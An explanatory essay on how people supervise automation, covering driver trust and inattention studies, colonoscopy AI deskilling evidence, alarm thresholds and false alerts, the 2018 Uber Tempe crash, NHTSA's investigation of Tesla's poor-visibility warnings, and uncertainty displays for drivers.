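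The four drivers with middling trust also avoided the object. The low-trust and high-trust groups showed surprise at almost the same time, so the high-trust drivers as a whole were no slower to notice something unusual, but they waited longer to act. At 70 km/h, the typical low-trust driver began to steer about 37 metres from the object, and the typical high-trust driver about 21 metres.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers constantly predict how fast an object ahead should grow in their view, and act when it grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth before acting. Consistent with this, nearly all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. But some of them answered after hitting the object, which may have affected how they remembered their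 trust in the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore claim only an association between trust and crashing.

Some drivers were still inattentive. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) examined where 54 of the drivers looked throughout the drive. Three patterns were associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road ahead too little, keeping the gaze fixed on a narrow part of it, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common, and Pipkorn and colleagues report it in 70% of those who crashed. A rule combining the three patterns was very good at identifying who had crashed, but it was based on so few drivers that it needs testing on new ones.

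The drivers who crashed were looking at the object just beforehand, but many had supervised poorly for the previous half hour. A driver who hasn't been following the road closely may need longer to understand what they see, so the experiment doesn't fully separate a failure of attention from a failure of expectation.

An American experiment produced a less clear result. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested 96 people in a car whose steering assistance the researchers could make more or less capable. Half received training that matched the car's ability, and the rest received training that overstated or understated it. Participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched a video until the car drifted out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly appeared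 ahead.

Participants whose training had raised their expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of what the car could do. But neither the training nor the car's ability changed how quickly people responded to the emergency. Several drivers in every group didn't brake for the slow vehicle and left it to the adaptive cruise control. Afterwards, people in all groups spent more time with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Experiencing one failure apparently made them more watchful than the training had, which fits the 1993 finding that people detect failures better when reliability varies. Even so, their reported trust in the system did not fall significantly.

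### Detecting things without the machine after using it

All of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show whether months of using automation reduce people's skill. Medicine has better data, because doctors often do the same examination with and without computer assistance.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre, when doctors were getting used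 to the system.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were highly experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

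This is worrying evidence, but it doesn't establish that the doctors had lost skill. The study didn't compare randomly chosen groups of doctors, and other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier or more tired doctors might find less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended a screening programme, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. That may also have changed which patients they saw.

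The results with AI are another reason to doubt the main comparison. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than without AI in that period but lower than before AI was introduced. Either AI did not fully make up for a fall in the doctors' own performance, or patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. If the patients differed, the doctors' performance may have fallen less than the main comparison suggests.

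Most of the fall also came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The largest falls were at centres that started with high rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

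Even if the effect is real, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience would lose an ability within three months, and suggested that their habits might have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves propose that doctors became less motivated and less focused when AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

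van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable reading. They suggest that doctors with a reliable assistant may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what a growth is. The Polish study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, so it can't test this idea.

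A second letter, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, is more pessimistic. They fear that doctors will look for the AI's markings instead of for growths. An AI can't mark growths that the camera doesn't show, and current systems don't warn doctors when they have left part of the bowel wall out of view. Levartovsky and Kopylov also worry about sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues did not count these lesions, but agreed in their reply that any loss could be greater for them because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their own study as "hypothesis-generating".

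A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the less experienced group's share after AI was not significantly higher than before it.

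The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Pedersen and colleagues also point to a difference in design that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore last only as long as people keep using AI, which would make it more like a habit than a lost skill.

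Even a temporary habit would be dangerous in driving. A motorist who uses automation on the motorway and drives by hand in town switches back and forth like the Polish doctors, and might carry the habit of waiting for the machine into town, where it is off.

There is little other direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI held steady, although doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time. AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six trainees.

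### How far the experiments apply outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment know that someone is watching them, which could make them more careful than usual, but they may also feel safer. The Volvo drivers were on a closed track with no other traffic, and a safety driver and a researcher sat behind them. Some may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. All 76 were using automation, so we can't compare their 28% crash rate with one for people driving by hand in the same situation.

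Failures are also far more common in laboratory experiments than on the road. A driver in the Volvo experiment met an obstacle after half an hour, while the owner of a good automated car might go months without meeting one the car can't handle. If predictability makes people relax, real supervisors could do worse than the participants. But owners also learn where their own cars perform poorly, which participants can't learn in half an hour on a test track.

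More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use general experimental results to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. On this view, 18 experiments on the degree of automation may be of little help in predicting performance in a control room where several people and machines depend on each other. The two researchers would prefer to study such workplaces directly and develop principles from what they find.

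Research on partly automated cars has also produced mixed results, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some studies found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some of the disagreement may come from how long people had used the system, since a driver who is new to the automation and nervous about it may work as hard as when driving manually.

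There is good evidence that people notice less when automation is added, at least when they have other things to do and the machine rarely fails. The size of the effect is much less certain, and no study described here measured how many real road anomalies a person notices with and without automation.

### Fewer misses overall, but different ones

Human supervisors can notice less without the system becoming more dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 hazards appear on a road. The machine can recognise 950 of them and catches 99% of those. The other 50 are machine-blind hazards, which are of kinds it can't recognise at all, such as an unfamiliar sign of an emergency. A person driving by hand misses 5% of both kinds. A supervisor whose attention has drifted misses 60% of the hazards the machine doesn't catch.

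| Who is looking | Missed, of the 950 the machine can recognise | Missed, of the 50 machine-blind hazards | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person driving by hand | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Machine alone | 9.5 | 50 | 59.5 |
| Machine and supervisor | 5.7 | 30 | 35.7 |

With the machine and supervisor together, total misses fall from 50 to about 36, because the machine's monitoring almost never lapses and most hazards are ordinary ones that it handles well. But misses of hazards the machine can't detect rise twelvefold, from 2.5 to 30. Their share of all misses grows from 5% when a person drove to 84%.

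Overall safety figures would show a real improvement of 29%, but not that the person now catches only 20 of the 50 hazards the machine can't detect, down from 47 or 48. A company that looks only at the total could conclude that its supervisors are doing well, or that it doesn't need them. Without supervisors, the machine would miss 59.5 hazards and do worse than a person driving by hand.

The gain also depends on how common machine-blind hazards are. With the other figures unchanged, the automated system loses its advantage once there are more than about 74 of them in every 1,000. The same car and supervisor could therefore be safer than a manual driver on a quiet motorway and more dangerous among roadworks and emergency vehicles.

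Total harm also depends on how severe the missed hazards are. If missing a machine-blind hazard does, on average, more than about one and a half times as much harm as missing an ordinary one, the automated system causes more harm in total despite missing fewer hazards. The difference could be that large if the machine-blind group includes many people on foot, such as road workers or firefighters. Missing a machine-blind hazard could also do less harm than missing an ordinary one, if the machine mostly fails to recognise harmless oddities.

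Improving the machine may not help much. If it caught 99.9% of the hazards it can recognise instead of 99%, it would miss a tenth as many of them. But if that made the supervisor relax a little more and miss 70% of the hazards left instead of 60%, the total missed by both would still be about 36. Nearly all the hazards left to the supervisor would be ones the machine can't recognise, and a less watchful supervisor would catch fewer of them.

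The calculation assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to miss ordinary and machine-blind hazards. A strange scene might attract the supervisor's attention, so that they miss fewer machine-blind hazards. But the machine may slow down for some ordinary hazards before failing to deal with them, giving the supervisor a cue they wouldn't get with a machine-blind hazard.

Much of the loss comes from the change in the person's job. If the person kept driving and still missed only 5% of hazards, and the machine stepped in for those it recognised, together they would miss only about three of the 1,000. That figure assumes the driver stays as watchful as before, which is harder to ensure once they know the machine is there.

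## Warning thresholds, false alarms and late alerts

A supervisor who has stopped watching the road closely depends more on the machine's alerts. The methods described earlier can produce a doubt score, which should rise as the software's output becomes less reliable. It might rise when several networks give different outputs, or when much of the image is washed out. The score may change many times a second, so the manufacturer has to decide how high it must be to justify interrupting the driver.

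### From a doubt score to an alert

The simplest rule alerts the driver whenever the score passes a fixed threshold. But the scores for harmless and dangerous conditions overlap. Suppose streetlights reflected in a wet road score 0.6, while a thin fog that hides pedestrians from the camera scores 0.5. A threshold of 0.55 gives a false alarm for the reflections and misses the fog. Lowering it to 0.45 catches the fog but keeps the false alarm, while raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm but still misses the fog.

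Signal detection theory measures how well a detector separates the two kinds of case, wherever the threshold is:

d′ = z(share of real problems flagged) − z(share of normal cases flagged)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is about 2. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves d′ the same. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a higher d′, and so a better sensor, better software or more time to gather evidence.

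Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that the view really is degraded, given the score. An alert is worthwhile when

p × harm from a missed degradation > (1 − p) × harm from a false alert

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alert, the software should alert the driver whenever p is above about 0.1%, although nearly all the alerts close to that threshold will be false. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) write in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that designers often choose sensitive settings so that their alarms miss nothing critical. But the 0.1% threshold accounts only for the interruption a false alert causes. If each false alert also makes the driver slightly less likely to respond to the next real one, the threshold should be higher.

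Software can also reduce false alarms by waiting until the score has stayed above the threshold for a full second, so that a brief flash from another car's windscreen won't trigger an alert. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during that wait. A higher threshold also delays the alert when visibility gets worse gradually. If the score climbs by 0.1 a second as the road curves towards the sun, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 delays the alert by three seconds, or 90 metres. If the driver reaches a stopped car within those 90 metres, the late alert is no more help than a missed one.

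### When real problems are rare

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts when what it looks for is rare. In an invented example, someone drives for 100,000 minutes with the automation on, about four and a half years at an hour a day, and the cameras are seriously degraded in ten of those minutes. One detector flags 95% of the degraded minutes and 0.5% of the normal ones. A stricter one flags 70% of the degraded minutes and 0.02% of the normal ones.

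| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded minutes flagged, out of 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| False alerts | about 500 | about 20 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1.9% | 26% |
| Average driving time between false alerts | 3 hours 20 minutes | 83 hours |
| Chance that a silent minute is degraded | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

The share of alerts that are true comes from Bayes' rule:

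P(degraded | alert) = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate (the share of all minutes that are degraded), h is the share of degraded minutes flagged and f is the share of normal minutes flagged. The sensitive detector is wrong about only one normal minute in 200, but there are 99,990 normal minutes, so its false alerts swamp the 9.5 true ones.

The two detectors have a d′ of 4.2 and 4.1, so they could almost be the same detector at two settings. Moving from the sensitive setting to the strict one removes about 480 false alerts and adds 2.5 misses. An alert prevents a crash only if the driver responds, so the setting with fewer misses is not necessarily better. A driver who responds to every alert from the strict detector catches seven degradations. To catch as many with the sensitive detector, the driver would have to respond to 74% of its alerts, even though only about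 one in 54 is real.

A manufacturer can vary the threshold with driving conditions. Suppose eight of the ten degraded minutes fall within the 1,000 minutes the car spends facing a low sun. The car can predict those minutes from the time, its position and its heading. If it uses the sensitive setting then and the strict setting otherwise, it flags nine of the ten degraded minutes with only about 25 false alerts. This assumes that the detector's false alarm rate is the same when facing the sun. It is probably higher, because many views into a low sun are bright but still usable.

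### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance with an alarm, which means responding when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means doing other things while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance because people learn that the alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong, and misses reduce reliance because people learn that it can stay silent when something is.

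Wiczorek and colleagues measured compliance in 44 master's students who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, about six a minute. 30% of the containers were faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could rely only on the alarm system's output.

One group had an ordinary alarm with a green light and a red one. It showed red for 68 of the 100 containers, but only 43% of those were faulty. The students ignored 30 of the 68 alarms. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

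Ignoring the alarm was partly sensible. Students lost two points for each wrong decision, whether they repaired a good container or left a faulty one. A student who responded to every alarm would have made 40 wrong decisions, compared with 30 for one who ignored them all. Drivers have a much better reason to respond, because ignoring a real warning can kill someone, while checking a false one may take only a glance.

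Drivers can usually check an alert by looking at the road, but the students couldn't check theirs. In an earlier experiment with the same simulated plant, some participants could open the raw data before deciding. Those with an ordinary alarm checked 92% of its alerts and made far fewer wrong decisions, but got less of their other work done.

Looking at the road is a less reliable way to check an alert about a degraded camera, because the camera's view may be worse than the driver's. A driver who gets an alert in light haze but sees the road clearly may conclude that it was a false alarm. If this happens often, the driver will think the alerts are less reliable than they are.

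False alarms also disrupt whatever else a person is doing. Colcombe's dissertation on cockpit displays that warn of nearby aircraft included four experiments in which people received alerts while doing a steering-like tracking task or a memory task. They tracked less accurately and remembered less when there were more false alarms. Similarly, the driver of a Level 2 car, who should be watching the road, may look away to read a false alert on the screen.

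Drivers experience every false alarm but hardly any of the misses. With the strict detector in the example, only about one silent minute in 555 hours of driving is degraded, and usually nothing will be in the way at that moment. Drivers therefore learn to find the alerts annoying and to trust the silence. Manufacturers probably get similarly one-sided feedback, since owners can complain about a needless chime but not about a missing one they never knew they needed. Both kinds of feedback would push thresholds upwards, and a driver who trusts the silence has less reason to look up and catch a miss.

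### Graded alarms

An alarm with only two states doesn't show how strong the evidence is. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a likelihood alarm, which uses several thresholds to tell the user roughly how probable it is that something is wrong. The version they tested had four levels, two of them for different degrees of normal. The study had just four participants, who did better with the likelihood alarm than with an ordinary one, but only when they had a lot of other work to do.

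The most common later design has three levels. The light is green below the first threshold, yellow (a warning) between the two thresholds, and red (an alarm) above the second. A red light is correct more often than the alarm in a two-state system, and a yellow light is correct less often.

Wiczorek and colleagues gave their other two groups of students alarms of this kind, one with three levels and one with four. All three systems had the same d′ of 1.7 and flagged the same 68 containers, so they differed only in how they sorted the alerts.

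| System and alert | Alerts | Share that were real | Alerts the students responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels, red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels, yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels, red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels, amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four levels, yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

With graded alarms, the students chose better which alerts to respond to, but they didn't respond more often overall. They made the fewest wrong decisions with four alarm levels and the most with two. The significant improvement came entirely from fewer unnecessary repairs, as the number of faulty containers they missed didn't differ significantly between the groups.

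The table shows why. If the students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, as they had to without other information, they would have made about 22 unnecessary repairs and missed about 14 faulty containers with two levels. With three levels, they would have made about 10 or 11 unnecessary repairs and missed about 12 or 13 faulty containers, and with four, about nine and 10. Sorting the alerts helps people ignore the weak ones, but some weak alerts indicate real faults.

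Students with four levels also ignored nearly every yellow warning, as if it were green, and responded to most of the amber and red ones. They may have been treating the four levels as two, with a stricter threshold between them. If so, an ordinary two-level alarm set at that threshold should do just as well. A follow-up experiment with 60 students tested this, and the strict two-level alarm did best. It missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers, but the students responded to every alarm it gave, so fewer faulty containers got through overall than with any other system.

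This result is evidence against assuming that the most sensitive alarm is the safest, but it comes from a task in which 30% of containers were faulty and a miss was no worse than a needless repair. The strict alarm in that task was right 69% of the time, whereas even a strict detector on a road may be wrong most of the time.

Pilots have gained less from graded alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task while watching for conflicts with other aircraft, and extra alert levels brought no benefit. Colcombe's dissertation also found that graded alerts didn't make up for the disruption caused by a more sensitive threshold. Those alerts reflected how close another aircraft would come, which is not quite the same as how likely the alert is to be right.

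The rarity of real events would limit graded alarms in cars as well. Suppose the invented car detector used both of its thresholds, showing red above the strict one and yellow between the two. About one red alert in four would be real, which may be often enough for drivers to take red alerts seriously. Of about 480 yellow warnings, two or three would be real. Drivers would soon learn to ignore yellow, and would then be no better off than with the strict detector alone.

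### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 45 mph (72 km/h) while an employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but gave no audible alert until 0.2 seconds before.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed in between.

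| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
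| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software relabeled her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

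The changing labels were a clear sign that the classification was uncertain, but the software had no rule for turning them into an alert. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it would sound an alert and hand back control if a sensor failed, or even if it had trouble recording data. During this drive, it reported no sensor or system failures. An alert when the labels began alternating, 3.8 seconds before impact, might have been early enough. If the operator had taken 1.5 seconds to brake, the car would still have had about 46 metres left, and at the braking rate police calculated for that road, it needed about 22 to stop. But operators would learn to ignore such alerts if labels also alternated every few minutes for harmless objects.

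The software finally classified the situation as an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed unusually hard or abrupt braking. The software then waited one second without braking, a step that Uber called action suppression. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began, so she could respond only if she noticed the emergency herself.

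After the second was up, the car would brake up to Uber's limits if that could still avoid a collision. If it couldn't, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The operator would therefore hear the alert only when the software had already determined that it couldn't avoid a collision within those limits.

Uber limited the car's braking to 7 m/s². At that rate, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop when the emergency began, but it had about 22. Braking as hard as the road allowed, it would have needed about 21 metres, so it might just have stopped, or hit the pedestrian at a much lower speed than the actual 39 mph. These stopping distances ignore the time brakes take to build up pressure.

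The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, less than two tenths of a second after the alert. People usually take longer than that to react to a sound, so she was probably reacting to what she saw.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB said Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The late alert was therefore one of several failures, but it was the last chance to make up for her inattention. Uber had also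 switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, which the NTSB found removed a layer of protection.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in steps and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A car at that speed has more time to check a hazard before it must brake hard, so the result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

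Uber also changed how the software predicted people's paths. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Removing the delay changed the balance between false alarms and late reactions, but better prediction can reduce both, because the software recognises a real hazard sooner and has less need to wait.

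### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

NTSB has finished its investigation of the Tempe crash, but NHTSA is still investigating Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. It first described the possible problem as a failure of the car's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and later narrowed this to the degradation detection software and its warnings.

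On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured, and it is looking at six more incidents that may be related. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The upgrade doesn't mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective. The agency wrote that the data "raise concerns", and in a July letter to Tesla it still called the problem an "alleged defect".

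NHTSA reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the software missed the poor visibility or gave an alert only just before the crash, but it hasn't published how many crashes involved each failure. Those counts would be useful because a late alert might come sooner with a lower threshold or a shorter wait, while a detector that hardly responds to dust needs better training or another sensor. The agency also reviewed Tesla's responses and found more crashes in similar conditions. In each, the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

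Tesla introduced the degradation detector when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it sent NHTSA its report on the fatal Arizona crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier alert helps only if the driver responds in time, so the update might not have prevented those three. Tesla apparently didn't expect it to have made a difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one.

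The number of crashes, nine, doesn't measure how often the detector works, because when it warns a driver in time there is usually no crash for NHTSA to count. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. The counts of right and wrong detections that NHTSA requested in its July letter would be a better measure of how often the detector works.

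In the letter, NHTSA also asks about Tesla's decisions on this trade-off. It wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether the company studied how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to step in.

Tesla may have had a good reason for the change. If the alert often appeared when drivers could see that the car was coping, red and a chime would have annoyed them, and they would have learned to ignore it. Yellow would then have indicated more accurately how likely a problem was. But Tesla could have kept the chime for the strongest evidence of degradation, as in a graded alarm. We can't tell from the experiments with coloured alerts whether the change was a mistake, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the old alert was right.

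NHTSA also asked Tesla for every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. For each change, Tesla must give the number of correct and incorrect detections and describe any trade-offs it observed, such as more misses. The answer should show whether Tesla made its detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms, though NHTSA doesn't claim in the letter that it did. NHTSA asks, too, what confidence value triggers each alert, whether drivers can swipe alerts away, and how many alerts before each crash were "non-driver facing". That last count might show whether the software registered a problem before a crash without alerting the driver.

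Needless braking is a problem for drivers, but NHTSA seems to consider it less dangerous than a miss. On the day it sent the letter, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A manufacturer that weighed the two errors as NHTSA seems to would accept quite a few false alarms to avoid a miss.

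Another sensor might reduce both errors. NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching what cameras miss, though Electrek hasn't seen it. The article also quotes messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended using cameras alone: "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better, but said that no such radar existed at the time. His argument is about d′, which a second sensor improves only if it adds more information than noise. A poor radar that reports obstacles under every bridge might add more noise. The argument is weaker in heavy glare, when the camera's own signal is poor.

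Tesla's general position is that FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. On that view, the driver is responsible for noticing glare whether or not an alert appears. Tesla has also said that direct photon counting, a new way of reading the camera sensor, eliminates the degradation that glare causes. In March, NHTSA didn't know when the update to the degradation detector had reached customers or which cars had it.

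Tesla's advertising may lead drivers to rely more on the absence of an alert, whatever the detector's actual miss rate. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has little reason to be suspicious when the car enters fog and shows no alert.

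Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 questions, including those about alert thresholds and false detections, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The answer about the yellow alert was still due in August. By early December 2026, NHTSA appeared not to have published Tesla's answers, announced a recall or closed the case, so Tesla's reasons for removing the chime were still not public.

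## Do continuous displays of uncertainty help supervisors?

A continuous display shows the software's changing estimate of its own reliability at all times, so it needs no alert threshold. Drivers can watch the road more closely as doubt rises, and may already be prepared when a takeover request comes. Experiments since 2013 mostly support this. But the researchers nearly always made sure the display was accurate. No experiment described here measured how well drivers catch a hazard while the display wrongly shows high confidence.

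### What each display asks of a driver

The simplest displays use a picture, such as the confused face with open palms in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*. Drivers can understand it at a glance, but it can only be on or off. Kunze and colleagues doubt that designers could add levels by varying the expression, because people find it hard to identify small differences between faces.

Helldin's display has seven bars that fill up as the car's confidence rises. The heartbeat display combines an animated pulse with a number. Both can show gradual changes, but drivers have to keep looking down at the instrument panel to follow them. Kunze and colleagues therefore made the screen turn red for half a second whenever the displayed heart rate rose, to catch the eye of a driver who was looking elsewhere.

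A head-up display can show the automation's uncertainty in the driver's view of the road, so the driver does not have to look away to read it. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, designed an overlay on the lane for uncertainty about steering and a set of bars for uncertainty about braking and accelerating. But the marks could cover a small object, and drivers have two levels of uncertainty to follow instead of one.

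Other designs don't need the driver's central vision. A driver reading a phone can notice a light changing at the edge of vision. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, but few people would tolerate a continuous sound for an hour. Vibration in a seat or belt disturbs nobody else in the car, and a belt can also indicate where the system is uncertain by vibrating on the side of the body facing that area.

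### Taking over after a warning

In the experiment with the face, drivers in a simulator did other tasks while the automation drove. One group had the face and the other didn't, and everyone used both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, the group with the face had a longer time to collision (the time left before impact if nobody changes course). They were also more aware of the situation and knew more about the automation's fallibility.

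Helldin and colleagues tested their bars on 59 drivers in simulated snow. Compared with drivers without the bars, those who had them spent more time looking away from the road but took control sooner when they needed to.

The heartbeat experiment had 34 participants. After 30 to 40 minutes of practice, they spent 20 minutes on a simulated motorway, searching for targets on a tablet while the car drove at 70 mph. Near the end, when the fog was thickest, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so drivers had to know about both vehicles to avoid a crash.

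| Average for each group | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 seconds | 1.64 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The difference in time to collision is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Drivers with the heartbeat apparently didn't react much faster, but they left more room and swerved less. This fits the idea that they already knew what was around them. They had also correctly answered more questions about the traffic when the researchers froze the simulation.

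Both groups could see the fog, but drivers without the display did as many search tasks in thick fog as in clear air and reported the same trust in the car. They may not have known that fog affects a car's sensors. If so, much of what the display conveyed was that fact, and a briefing beforehand might have conveyed some of it. The researchers warned both groups that the automation could fail, but explained the uncertainty display only to those who had it.

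The vibration belt produced an even larger difference, though the participants were driving the car themselves. In *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020), 14 drivers wore a belt with 16 small motors. When another vehicle was less than nine seconds from colliding with theirs, the belt vibrated on the side the vehicle was coming from, and more strongly as the collision got closer. If the car's sensors couldn't determine which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration moved back and forth across both directions once a second. Drivers tried to keep to 120 km/h in fog that hid everything more than 33 metres away, or about one second ahead at that speed.

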